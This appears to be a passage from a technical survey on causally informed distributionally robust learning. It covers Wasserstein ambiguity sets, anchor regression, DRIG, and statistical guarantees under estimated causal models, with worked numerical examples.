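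Tests of robust methods often include changes of this kind. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) uses a model in which an outcome $Y$ produces a child variable $Y+\varepsilon$, and the features mix this child with a cause of $Y$. The test distributions replace the child by $-Y+\varepsilon$, $-2Y+\varepsilon$ or $Y+3\varepsilon$. Only the last keeps the equation and changes the noise. Since $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, tripling it gives a squared noise distance of $(3-1)^2=4$, so a structural causal ball of radius 2 contains the result. Under the original equation, the two sign flips would need child noises of $-2Y+\varepsilon$ and $-3Y+\varepsilon$, which depend on $Y$, so no structural causal ball contains them.

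Graph-causal balls allow new equations, provided that they use only arrows already in the graph. The plan that leaves ages unchanged and sets education to 0 is graph-causal in both directions, so a graph-causal ball contains this hard intervention at a transport cost of 5. The ball still limits how much the answer to a causal question can change.

### Treatment effects

Cheridito and Eckstein prove such a limit for the average treatment effect. Let $T$ be a binary treatment, $Y$ a bounded outcome and $C$ the direct causes of $T$. Assume that the probability of treatment given $C$, written $e(C)$, always lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some $\eta>0$. Then the average treatment effects of two distributions compatible with the graph differ by at most a constant times the graph-causal distance between them, computed with $p=1$ and a ground cost that adds up the changes in the variables.

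The proof starts from a formula that needs only observational data. If everyone received the treatment, the mean outcome would be

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{T\,Y}{e(C)}\Big],$$

because dividing by $e(C)$ gives more weight to treated people who were unlikely to be treated. When a transport plan moves a person from $(C,T,Y)$ to $(C',T',Y')$, three things in this formula can change. The changes in $T$ and $Y$ are part of the transport cost. The change in the weight $1/e(C)$ is the difficult part, because it depends on a conditional probability, and a plain plan can leave nearly every data point in place while altering such probabilities drastically.

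A two-way graph-causal plan cannot do this, because it transports the old treatment distribution to the new one conditional on the causes. The two treatment probabilities therefore differ by at most the probability that the plan changes the person's treatment, and each such change has a transport cost of 1. The assumption on $\eta$ limits the change in the weights, since $1/e$ changes by at most $1/\eta^2$ times the change in $e$.

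For outcomes between 0 and 1, the three contributions add up to a constant of $2(1/\eta+1/\eta^2)$, which is 220 at $\eta=0.1$. Two treatment effects on this scale differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.009. The theorem establishes continuity but is of little direct use for choosing a radius.

Cheridito and Eckstein's counterexample for the plain Wasserstein distance has three variables: wealth, drinking wine and good health. Half the people are rich, with wealth $\varepsilon$, and half are poor, with wealth 0. A rich person drinks wine with probability 0.9 and, independently, is healthy with probability 0.9. For a poor person both probabilities are 0.1. Wine has no effect on health at either level of wealth, so the treatment effect is 0.

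Now set everyone's recorded wealth to 0. This moves half the mass by $\varepsilon$, so the plain distance is at most $\varepsilon/2$. But wealth no longer explains anything, and the joint distribution of the other two variables is

| | Healthy | Not healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks wine | $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01)=0.41$ | 0.09 |
| Does not | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The probability of good health is $0.41/0.5=0.82$ among drinkers and 0.18 among the others. Because wealth no longer varies, there is nothing to adjust for, and the formula gives a treatment effect of $0.82-0.18=0.64$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

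The graph-causal distance between the two distributions is $0.8+\varepsilon/2$, so it does distinguish them. After the change, wealth has a single value, so a two-way plan must make the new wine and health values independent of the old wealth. Among the rich, the share of wine drinkers must fall from 0.9 to 0.5, at a cost of 0.4. The probability of good health must change from 0.9 to 0.82 for the new drinkers and to 0.18 for the new abstainers, which adds a cost of $\tfrac12(0.08+0.72)=0.4$. By symmetry, the cost is the same among the poor.

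This protection depends on the two-way requirement. Erasing wealth and leaving everything else unchanged is a one-way graph-causal plan with transport cost $\varepsilon/2$. A one-way ball of arbitrarily small radius around the original distribution can therefore contain the misleading distribution.

### Small errors in the equations

Although the distance registers such differences, the stability bound from the last section ensures that two nearly identical causal models remain close. Cheridito and Eckstein prove the bound by pairing each noise in one model with its counterpart in the other, using a separate optimal transport plan for each variable. They then run both sets of equations on the paired noises, which produces a two-way graph-causal plan. Because the original equations are Lipschitz, a small discrepancy in a cause can grow only by a bounded factor as it passes to the effects.

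The bound uses the largest change in an equation's output over all inputs. Suppose ages are uniform between $-3$ and 3, the effect of age falls from 2 to 1.9, and the ground cost is absolute distance. The education equation changes by at most 0.3, and the constant in the proof is 3, so the bound is 0.9. The actual distance is at most 0.15, the transport cost of keeping ages fixed and changing education. If ages are normally distributed, the largest change is infinite and so is the bound, although the actual distance is still small.

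When continuous noise determines who receives the treatment, the treatment equation jumps from 0 to 1. It is therefore not Lipschitz, and the stability bound does not apply. In this case, the two results cannot be combined directly to show that small errors in the equations lead to small errors in the treatment effect.

Visentin and Cheridito test prediction under larger changes of this kind. They compare an ordinary regression with one restricted to the direct causes of the target, using many random interventions that alter equations linearly without fixing any variable. As the interventions grow stronger, the worst-case error of the ordinary regression rises quickly, while that of the restricted regression remains stable. The ordinary regression deteriorates first in its worst cases. The restricted regression is still robust when trained on artificial data from a generative model that does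 not use the graph, but its worst-case performance is clearly poorer than with data from a model that does.

### Anchor regression

A second line of work specifies a set of interventions and uses the resulting distributions as the ambiguity set, without using transport. In the best-known version, *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), the training data indicate which interventions to expect.

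The method needs an observed variable $S$, the anchor, that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects. It could be the hospital or the experimental batch that a record comes from. Collect the features $X$, the target $Y$ and hidden variables $H$ in one vector $Z$, which follows the linear equations

$$Z=BZ+\varepsilon+MS,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $S$. The analyst needs neither $B$ nor $M$. All variables have mean zero. For a coefficient vector $b$, the residual $Y-b^\top X$ has a part that the anchor predicts, $\mathbb{E}[Y-b^\top X\mid S]$, and a remainder. Anchor regression minimises

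$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{part predicted by the anchor})^2\big].$$

Anchor regression is ordinary least squares at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0$, it removes the anchor's influence by partialling it out. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, it approaches instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficient if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$.

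Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst-case error over all shift interventions that replace $MS$ by a vector $v$ with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[SS^\top]\,M^\top.$$

The sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. Solving the linear equations turns the residual into $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on $b$. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$. Under the constraint, the largest value of the second term is $\gamma\,w^\top M\,\mathbb{E}[SS^\top]M^\top w$, which equals the penalty. The matrix $M$ fixes the directions of the shifts and $\gamma$ fixes their strength, so the method covers shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in the training data.

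In their main example, $S$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X:=S+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

with $H$ and both noises standard normal. The residual is $(1-b)S+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$. Minimising the penalised error gives $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If a shift of size $t$ replaces $S$, the mean squared error is $(1-b)^2(t^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1$.

| Method | $b$ | Error without shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
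|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma=0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient ($\gamma=\infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift of $X$, but this error is lower than that of anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ only for shifts above 3.46. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the causal coefficient is often too conservative for prediction.

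The direction of a shift matters as much as its strength. A shift of $t$ in the hidden variable $H$ adds $(3-b)^2t^2$ to the error, and under this shift the causal coefficient is the worst of the four and partialling out is the best. Anchor regression doesn't protect against this shift, because the anchor never moved $H$ in the training data. The model also allows anchors that affect $H$ or $Y$, and the set then includes shifts of those variables.

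Hard interventions are outside this set too. If a policy sets $X$ to 0 for everyone, the error is $\mathbb{E}[(2H+\varepsilon_Y)^2]=5$ for every $b$, which exceeds the worst-case error of 4.43 guaranteed at $\gamma=5$. To reproduce the policy, $v$ would have to equal $-H-\varepsilon_X$, but the theorem requires shifts that do not depend on the noise. The structural causal set excludes $E:=0$ for a similar reason.

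### Unrecorded anchors, rare shifts and changes in variance

Three extensions relax different parts of this setup. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) considers an anchor, such as socioeconomic status, that is observed only through a noisy proxy. Using the proxy in place of the anchor shrinks the set. For an anchor with variance 1 and $\gamma=5$, anchor regression covers shifts with a mean square of up to 5. If half the proxy's variance is measurement noise, the limit falls to $1+4\cdot0.5=3$. The analyst cannot correct for this with one proxy, because its noise level cannot be estimated from the data. Two proxies with independent errors restore the full set, provided that each picks up every direction in which the anchor varies. The paper also centres the set on a particular expected shift instead of on the training average.

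*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) addresses data in which large shifts are rare. One example has two features. In 90% of the data the first feature shifts by 1 or $-1$, and in the other 10% the second shifts by 3 or $-3$. The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, so covering the rare shift of 3 requires $0.9\gamma\ge9$, or $\gamma\ge10$. The set then also includes shifts of 3 in the first feature, three times as large as any observed in that feature, and accuracy on the common cases suffers. The new method replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst tenth of the data. With $\gamma=1$, its set is the diamond whose corners are the four training shifts.

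However, the guarantee averages the noise over all environments, so covering the rare environment's shift does not bound the error there if that environment is also much noisier. Londschien intends this, because methods that minimise the worst environment's total error concentrate on noisy environments even when those environments have not shifted.

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to interventions that change the noise in any way, in a method called DRIG. The training data come from several environments with the same linear equations. One of them, environment 0, has the smallest noise. The method minimises the error there plus $\gamma$ times the weighted average by which the other environments exceed it. Let $S^e$ now be the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment $e$ and $\omega^e$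 the environment's weight. The resulting rule is optimal against every noise $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\,(S^e-S^0).$$

DRIG is equivalent to anchor regression if the environments differ only by constant shifts. If they also differ in variance, DRIG's ambiguity set is larger. With two environments, anchor regression protects in at most two dimensions, whereas DRIG protects in every dimension if every noise variable has changed.

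In one of their examples, $X:=\varepsilon_X$ and $Y:=2X+\varepsilon_Y$, where the noise terms each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. A second, equally weighted environment adds to $X$ an independent normal variable with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The mean square of this added variable is therefore 1.25. The coefficients and errors follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Coefficient | Error without perturbation | Error with mean square $5\times1.25$ |
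|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, environment 0 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.31 |
| Least squares, both environments | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.38 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Causal coefficient | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the perturbation is in the variance, so anchor regression makes little use of it.

The DRIG set can contain hard interventions because, unlike the structural causal set, it does not require independent noises. In the model of age and education, suppose a second environment doubles both noise variances and each environment has weight one half. The right side of the condition is then $1+\gamma/2$ times the identity matrix. The intervention $E:=0$ has the noises $(U_A,-2U_A)$, whose second-moment matrix has largest eigenvalue 5, so the set contains this intervention when $\gamma\ge8$. At $\gamma=8$, the best rule is guaranteed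 an error of at most 5, and its actual error under the intervention is 4. The best rule is still $b=2$ because the set also contains independent noises of the same size, against which no other coefficient does better.

All of these theorems are for linear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends the penalty to boosted decision trees, in a method called anchor boosting, and applies it to data from intensive-care units.

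### Listing the interventions separately

If a policy might replace an equation, the learner can also put that policy into the problem directly. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for a different learning task. A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one, for instance from individual cells to an organ. It should make no difference whether one intervenes in the detailed model and then applies the map, or applies the map and then makes the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. The learner looks for a linear map $\tau$ that solves

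$$\min_\tau\ \sup_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\big[\text{mismatch}(\tau,\rho,\iota)\big],$$

where $\rho$ ranges over plain Wasserstein balls around the noise distributions of the two models, and $\iota$ over a given list of hard interventions. The adversary changes the noise, and each intervention on the list then sends the changed noise through its own modified equations. Replaced mechanisms thus carry no transport price.

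The same arrangement changes the prediction rule $bA$ for education even at radius zero. If the list contains "no intervention" and $E:=0$ with equal weights, the average error is $\tfrac12\big((2-b)^2+1\big)+\tfrac12b^2$. The best coefficient is 1, with an average error of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for $b=2$. If the learner minimises the larger of the two errors instead, the best coefficient is 1.25 and both errors are 1.56. Felekis and colleagues use the average because it is easier to compute. It gives little protection against an intervention with a small weight and none against one missing from the list.

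In their experiments on heavily corrupted images of coloured digits, the robust map had an error of 215 with the radius from their theory and 48 with the best radius. The best alternative had an error of 471, and the same approach without robustness had an error of about 22,200. On battery manufacturing data the robust map's error was only slightly lower, 297 against 320, with standard deviations around 150. On clean data from linear models the non-robust map was slightly better. The corruption in these comparisons is added noise, so they test the Wasserstein part of the method more than its treatment of interventions.

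*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) studies rules that choose an action based on observed circumstances, and treats the causal mechanisms as uncertain. Its ambiguity set is a class of structural causal models, which it searches by mathematical programming. Users can specify which parts of the model they are unsure of, so they can include a replaced equation without also including every other distribution at the same distance.

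Transport sets based on equations or graphs require causal knowledge but can work with data from a single environment. Anchor regression and DRIG do not need a graph, although they learn only from variation in the training data.

| Ambiguity set | What the analyst must supply, besides a radius or strength | Interventions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ball, feature-space cost | A distance between data points | Any whose price fits the budget |
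| Plain ball, noise-space cost | The structural equations | Any whose price fits, with each shift priced where it enters |
| Graph-causal ball | The causal graph | New noises, and new equations along existing arrows |
| Structural causal ball | The equations, with independent noises | New noises, including hard interventions on variables without causes |
| Anchor regression | An observed anchor and linear relations | Shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data |
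| DRIG | Several environments, one with the least noise, and linear relations | Any noise whose second moments fit the bound |
| Robust causal abstraction | Both graphs, known or estimated equations, and a matched list of interventions | The listed interventions, combined with new noises |

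## Statistical guarantees and errors in the causal model

The calculations so far used a given nominal distribution, radius and causal model. In practice the nominal distribution comes from a finite sample, the radius has to allow for sampling error, and the causal model may be wrong.

A robust method can have two kinds of statistical guarantee, coverage and performance. Coverage means that, with high probability, the ambiguity set contains the distribution that produced the data. The worst-case loss is then at least the true loss, for every model and every loss function. A performance guarantee is weaker. It means that the true loss of the learned model is at most the worst-case loss plus a small error. Coverage implies a performance guarantee, but a performance guarantee can hold even when the set does not contain the true distribution.

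### Rebuilding the nominal distribution from noise samples

Suppose the sample contains $N$ independent observations of $d$ numbers each. If $d>2p$, the $p$-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. The rate is slow because halving the distance from a typical point to the nearest observation takes about $2^d$ times as many observations. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) use a known lower bound to show that no faster power of $N$ is possible for a distribution with a density on a compact convex set.

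Their remedy is to centre the ball on the rebuilt nominal distribution described earlier, which recombines the noises of the observations in every possible way. This requires only a one-dimensional estimate for each noise, with an error of order $N^{-1/(2p)}$. If the $p$-th power of the ground cost is a sum over noises, the $p$-th powers of these errors add up. The radius needed for the ball to contain the true distribution is therefore also of order $N^{-1/(2p)}$. The number of noises $n$ no longer affects the exponent but still affects the constant, and the paper's proof includes a factor of $n$.

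| $d=10$, $p=1$, $N=10{,}000$ | Plain ball around the raw sample | Structural causal ball around the rebuilt distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, ignoring constants | $N^{-1/10}\approx0.40$ | $N^{-1/2}=0.01$ |
| Data needed to halve the radius | 1,024 times as much | 4 times as much |
| Distance to the truth for ten uniform noises | More than 0.81 | About 0.03 |

The last row includes the constants and assumes ten independent noises between 0 and 1, with a cost equal to the sum of the absolute changes in the noises. The first figure follows from how little of a ten-dimensional cube can lie close to 10,000 points. The second is the sum of ten one-dimensional errors of about 0.003 each. With $p=2$ the advantage is smaller, because the structural rate is then $N^{-1/4}=0.1$.

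The printed bound contains a mistake. For confidence level $1-\epsilon$ and one-dimensional noises, the paper gives the radius as

$$\big(N\ln(Cn/\epsilon)\big)^{-1/(2p)}.$$

In the printed formula, the logarithm multiplies $N$, so the radius would shrink as the required confidence rises. The theorem used in the proof, quoted in the appendix, has the usual form $(\ln(C/\epsilon)/N)^{1/(2p)}$. For a single noise with $p=1$, $N=10{,}000$ and the other constants set to 1, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers the printed radius from 0.0058 to 0.0038. With the usual form, it rises from 0.017 to 0.026. The paper's bound for the plain ball has the same slip. Neither slip affects the exponent of $N$.

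### Where the faster rate comes from

The faster rate comes from centring the ball on the rebuilt distribution. As shown earlier, the plain and structural distances from the rebuilt distribution to the true distribution are equal when the cost is a sum over noises. A plain ball with the same cost and centre therefore contains the true distribution at the same small radius, and it has an exact dual, which the structural ball lacks. Restricting the transport plans removes further distributions from the ball but does not make the radius shrink any faster.

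The gain also depends on independence rather than causation. Chaouach and colleagues obtain it for data whose components are already independent. Kharitenko and colleagues consider components that are independent and share one distribution. If a transport budget of $\rho$ covers that distribution, a budget of $n\rho$ covers the joint distribution of $n$ components, so the number of components again enters as a factor, not in the exponent. A causal model provides a way to find independent coordinates when the observed variables depend on one another.

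If the analyst has to estimate the equations, the error can again depend on the dimension. The classical rate for estimating a twice-differentiable function of $k$ variables is $N^{-2/(4+k)}$. For a variable with nine direct causes and 10,000 observations, this is 0.24, far above the 0.01 in the table. Linear equations avoid the problem because their coefficients have errors of order $N^{-1/2}$. The claim to break the curse of dimensionality is therefore correct for known equations and independent noises, but for unknown equations it depends on how simple they are.

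### Good performance without coverage

Plain Wasserstein learning can also avoid the curse of dimensionality if the aim is to bound the true loss. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows this for $p$ between 1 and 2 and a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the true loss is at most the worst-case loss plus a remainder of order $N^{-1}$, for all parameter values at once. The result requires a true distribution without heavy tails and a family of losses that is not too complex. The constants still depend on the dimension, though only mildly in Gao's applications.

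As in the earlier formulas, a small radius $\delta$ adds about $\delta$ times the variation of the loss to the average loss. This variation is the steepest slope of the loss for $p=1$ and the root mean square of its gradient for $p=2$. It also limits how far the sample average is likely to be from the true average, so a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ adds about as much as the sample average could fall below the true average through sampling error. Coverage requires this protection for every function with bounded slope, but a learner needs it only for the losses of the models under consideration.

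For ten independent standard normal variables, 10,000 observations and losses of the form $\theta^\top z$, with Euclidean cost and $p=1$, the worst-case loss is the sample average loss plus $\delta\|\theta\|$. With 95% probability, the sample mean is within 0.043 of the true mean, so the worst-case loss with $\delta=0.043$ is at least the true loss for every $\theta$ at once. The true distribution is more than 0.8 away from the empirical distribution, far outside a ball of that radius.

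Gao also describes an intermediate approach by Blanchet and colleagues. The ball only has to contain some distribution that shares an optimal decision with the true one. This too permits a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, but the argument holds only in the limit as the sample size grows and the dimension stays fixed.

These performance bounds apply to the population that produced the sample. If the model will be used on a population that has shifted by a distance $s$, the radius must also allow for the shift. If the ball is centred on the rebuilt distribution and the cost is a sum over noises, the triangle inequality holds, so a radius of $s$ plus the sampling error covers the shifted population. In the example with $d=10$, a shift of 0.2 requires a radius of 0.21, ignoring constants, compared with 0.60 for a plain ball around the raw sample. Performance bounds for a fixed radius do not need this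 allowance, because they compare the worst case around the sample with the worst case around the true distribution.

### Grouping observations for adapted distances

For two-way causal plans, a larger sample may not help at all. *Estimating Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the lack of repeated values described earlier, which means that the first value of a path in a raw sample of continuous data reveals the rest of the path.

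Suppose the first value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is an independent fair coin worth 0 or 1. No first value repeats in the sample, so there the first value determines the coin. Whenever a two-way plan matches two first values, it must also transport one conditional distribution of the coin to the other, which here means turning a fair coin into a fixed result at a transport cost of 0.5. The adapted distance with $p=1$ is therefore at least 0.5 for every sample size, while the plain distance goes to zero as the sample grows. A two-way ball of radius 0.4 around the raw sample never contains the true distribution. The one-way causal ball contains it at a small radius, but only because this ball is identical to the plain one when covariates do not repeat.

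Grouping nearby values solves this problem. Backhoff and colleagues (2020) divide the range of values at each date into equal cells and move every observation to the centre of its cell. Paths that started in the same cell then share a first value, so their later values can be used to estimate the conditional distribution given that first value.

Narrower cells reduce the rounding error but contain fewer observations. With one number per date and two dates, cells of width $N^{-r}$ cause a rounding error of order $N^{-r}$. Each cell contains about $N^{1-r}$ observations, so the conditional distributions have errors of order $N^{-(1-r)/2}$. The two errors are of the same order when $r=1/3$.

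| Observations in the coin example | Cells per date | Observations per cell | Distance of raw sample to truth | Distance of grouped sample to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | At least 0.5 | About 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | At least 0.5 | About 0.011 |

Backhoff and colleagues (2020) prove that the grouped sample converges to the truth in adapted distance for every distribution on a bounded range. For a rate they assume that the conditional distribution of the next value changes in a Lipschitz way with the past. With $T$ dates and $d$ numbers per date, the expected distance is then at most a constant times

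$$N^{-1/(T+1)}\ \text{ for } d=1,\qquad N^{-1/(2T)}\log(N+1)\ \text{ for } d=2,\qquad N^{-1/(dT)}\ \text{ for } d\ge3.$$

The probability of exceeding this bound by more than $t$ falls exponentially in $Nt^2$, so a higher confidence level adds only a term of order $N^{-1/2}$ to the bound.

The last rate equals the plain Wasserstein rate for $dT$ numbers, and *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* points out that it cannot be improved in general. For ten dates with one number each and 10,000 observations, the adapted rate is 0.43 and the plain rate is 0.40, ignoring constants. Respecting the order of information therefore hardly slows convergence on long paths, but it does not remove the curse of dimensionality.

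The grouped sample is also a better centre for one-way causal balls. The one-way distance never exceeds the two-way distance, so a one-way ball around the grouped sample contains the true distribution whenever the two-way ball of the same radius does. Grouping makes covariates repeat, so the causal constraint has an effect.

Backhoff and colleagues (2020) modify the estimator and obtain much better rates when each value depends on the past only through the previous value. In this case, with one number per date, the balance above suggests a rate of $N^{-1/3}$ regardless of the number of dates, which is 0.046 for 10,000 observations. Missing arrows in a causal graph should help in the same way, because the analyst then needs to group observations only by a variable's direct causes.

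Later work relaxes the conditions. *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures on $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Acciaio and Hou, 2022) extends the method to unbounded data, with rates that depend on how many moments exist, and shows that a non-uniform grid needs weaker assumptions. *Convergence of the Adapted Empirical Measure for Mixing Observations* (Mirmominov and Wiesel, 2025) allows dependent observations, as long as the dependence fades. This matters for forecasting, where the sample often consists of stretches of a single long history.

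Assuming smoothness is another way to avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) bounds the adapted distance between smooth distributions by the plain distance. It uses this bound to show that an estimator that smooths the sample with a kernel approaches the rate $N^{-1/2}$ when the true density is very regular. The analyst has to justify this assumption about the population, as with the assumption of independent noises.

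### Learning with an estimated cost

When the causal model comes from data, a noise-space cost contains an estimation error of its own. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) bound its effect on learning. Let $P^*$ be the true distribution, $R_\delta(P^*,\theta)$ the worst-case loss around it under the true cost, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters learned from the sample with the estimated cost. They assume that the estimated cost between any two points is wrong by at most $M_dN^{-\eta}$. With probability at least $1-2\epsilon$,

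$$R_\delta(P^*,\hat\theta)-\inf_\theta R_\delta(P^*,\theta)\ \le\ \frac{c_0+c_1\delta^{1-p}+c_3\sqrt{\log(2/\epsilon)}}{\sqrt N}+c_2\,\delta^{1-p}N^{-\eta}.$$

The constant $c_0$ measures the complexity of the family of losses, and $c_3$ is proportional to the largest possible loss. The other two are $c_1=96LD^p$ and $c_2=2pLD^{p-1}M_d$, where $D$ is the diameter of the feature space and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes when the noises shift. For a fixed radius, the result guarantees that $\hat\theta$ is nearly as robust as the best parameters for that radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the radius suits the shifts that will occur.

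The last term comes from the error in the cost. With a fixed radius, it eventually dominates if $\eta<1/2$, which is typical when the equations are nonlinear and their form is unknown. For linear equations, $\eta$ is usually $1/2$ and all terms shrink at the same rate. With $p=2$, $\eta=1/4$ and $L=D=M_d=1$, for example, the cost term overtakes the $c_1$ term only at about 330,000 observations. At a radius of 0.1, both terms are then about 1.7, but a loss with slope 1 on a space of diameter 1 can vary by at most 1. With these constants, the theorem therefore establishes convergence but gives no useful numerical bound.

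For $p>1$ the bound gets worse as the radius shrinks, because of the factor $\delta^{1-p}$. With $p=2$ the terms behave as follows.

| Radius | Sampling term $c_1\delta^{-1}N^{-1/2}$ | Cost term $c_2\delta^{-1}N^{-\eta}$ for $\eta=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ | Shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ |
| $N^{-1/4}$ | Shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ | Stays constant |
| $N^{-1/2}$ | Stays constant | Grows like $N^{1/4}$ |

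When $\eta=1/4$, even the $N^{-1/4}$ rate at which the structural coverage radius shrinks for $p=2$ is therefore too fast for this theorem. For $p=1$ the factor equals 1, so shrinking the radius causes no problem.

Much of this growth in the cost term comes from the proof, which multiplies the error in the cost by the dual multiplier $\lambda$. Comparing the two costs directly gives a tighter bound. Suppose they differ by at most $a$, with $a\le\delta$, and the possible noise values form a convex set. A plan within the radius $\delta$ under one cost is within $\delta+a$ under the other. Shortening all its noise shifts by the same proportion brings it back within $\delta$ and lowers the loss by at most $La$. The same argument holds with the costs swapped, so the error in the cost changes the worst-case loss by at most $La$, whatever $p$ is. With the constants above, 10,000 observations and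 a radius of 0.1, the cost error's contribution to the bound falls from 4 to 0.2.

Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) give a theorem titled "Finite Sample Guarantee" for their relaxed structural distance with estimated equations. It establishes continuity, meaning that for any tolerance, the distance between two fixed distributions changes by less than that tolerance once the estimated equations are close enough to the true ones. The theorem does not involve the number of observations or the worst-case loss, and it gives no rate.

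The unrelaxed structural set lacks even this kind of continuity. Suppose the true model is $A:=U_A$, $E:=2A+U_E$ with independent standard normal noises, and the analyst estimates the slope as 1.99. Under the estimated equation, the education noise in the true population is $U_E+0.01A$, which depends on age. No structural causal ball built from the estimated equation therefore contains the true population, so the intended 95% coverage falls to 0%. The effect on performance is small, however, because the population with slope 1.99 and the original noises satisfies the estimated equation and is less than 0.01 away from the true population. The average of a loss with slope at most 1 therefore differs by less than 0.01 between the two. The relaxed distance is less sensitive to such estimation errors because it penalizes dependent noises instead of forbidding them.

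### Two models that fit equally well

More data reduces the error in an estimated slope but may never determine the direction of an arrow, as the first example of age and education showed. When the slope is 2, the following two models fit the same normal population.

| | Age causes education | Education causes age |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | $A:=U_A$, $E:=2A+U_E$ | $E:=U'_E$, $A:=0.4E+U'_A$ |
| Noise variances | Age 1, education 1 | Age 0.2, education 5 |
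| Noise changes when $(A,E)$ moves by $(1,2)$ | Age 1, education 0 | Age 0.2, education 2 |
| Squared noise-space cost | 1 | $0.04+4=4.04$ |

If age really causes education, shifting everyone's age by 1 moves each person by $(1,2)$. An analyst who assumes instead that education causes age, and allows a squared budget of 1, excludes this shift from the plain ball with noise-space cost. The analyst's cost for this move is too high by $\sqrt{4.04}-1\approx1.01$ at any sample size. The 2024 guarantee assumes that this error shrinks like $N^{-\eta}$, so it does not apply here.

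Measuring each noise in its own standard deviations removes the disagreement, since $0.04/0.2+4/5=1$. The two plain balls then coincide, but the two structural causal sets still differ. Suppose the standard deviation of age doubles while its effect on education stays the same. Under the true model, only one noise distribution has changed, so a structural causal ball of sufficient radius contains the new population. Under the reverse model, the implied age noise $A-0.4E$ now has a correlation of 0.51 with education, so the set excludes the new population at every radius. Rescaling does not change this, because the exclusion does not depend on cost.

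Additional knowledge or data can determine the causal direction. An analyst who knows that the two noises have equal variances can reject the reverse model. An analyst can also usually identify the direction when the equations are linear with non-normal noises, or nonlinear with additive noise. A second dataset in which only the spread of age differs would also be enough to identify it. If the standard deviation of age doubles, the regression of education on age keeps its slope of 2, but the slope of the regression of age on education rises from 0.40 to 0.47.

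### Hidden common causes

Both papers by Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi assume that no unobserved factor affects two variables. Suppose instead that age has no effect on education, but people in cities are both older and better educated, and the data do not record where anyone lives. Let age and education be jointly normal with variance 1 and covariance 0.5.

An analyst who regresses education on age finds a slope of 0.5 and a residual that is independent of age. The fitted model passes every test on these data, and the nominal distribution rebuilt from its noises converges to the true population. But the model implies that raising everyone's age by 1 would raise education by 0.5, when education would not change. The ambiguity set therefore uses the wrong transport cost for the shift it should cover, and its coverage of the training population does not reveal this error.

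Now suppose an experiment has shown that age has no effect. With the correct equations, the noises are age and education themselves, which have a correlation of 0.5. The nominal distribution is rebuilt as if they were independent, so it converges to the wrong population. With $p=2$, the plain distance between that population and the true one is 0.37 however much data is collected, and no structural causal ball contains the true distribution. A plain ball with the noise-space cost around the raw sample avoids this problem because it does not require independent noises, but its coverage radius again shrinks at the slow rate.

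## Comparison with plain Wasserstein robustness

At the same radius and ground cost, restricting the transport plans or the distributions can only lower the worst-case loss or leave it unchanged, because the restricted ball is a subset of the plain one. This holds for any restriction. For example, the set that contains only the nominal distribution has the lowest worst-case loss of all, but training against it is ordinary training. A lower worst-case loss at equal radius therefore shows that the set is smaller, not that it produces a better model.

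### Fairer comparisons

One alternative is equal coverage, where the analyst chooses each radius so that its set just contains the true distribution, or a particular future one, and compares the results. Another is to tune each radius separately by validation and compare the losses on fresh data. The most direct way to test a causal method is to measure its loss on a shifted population, ideally one produced by a real intervention.

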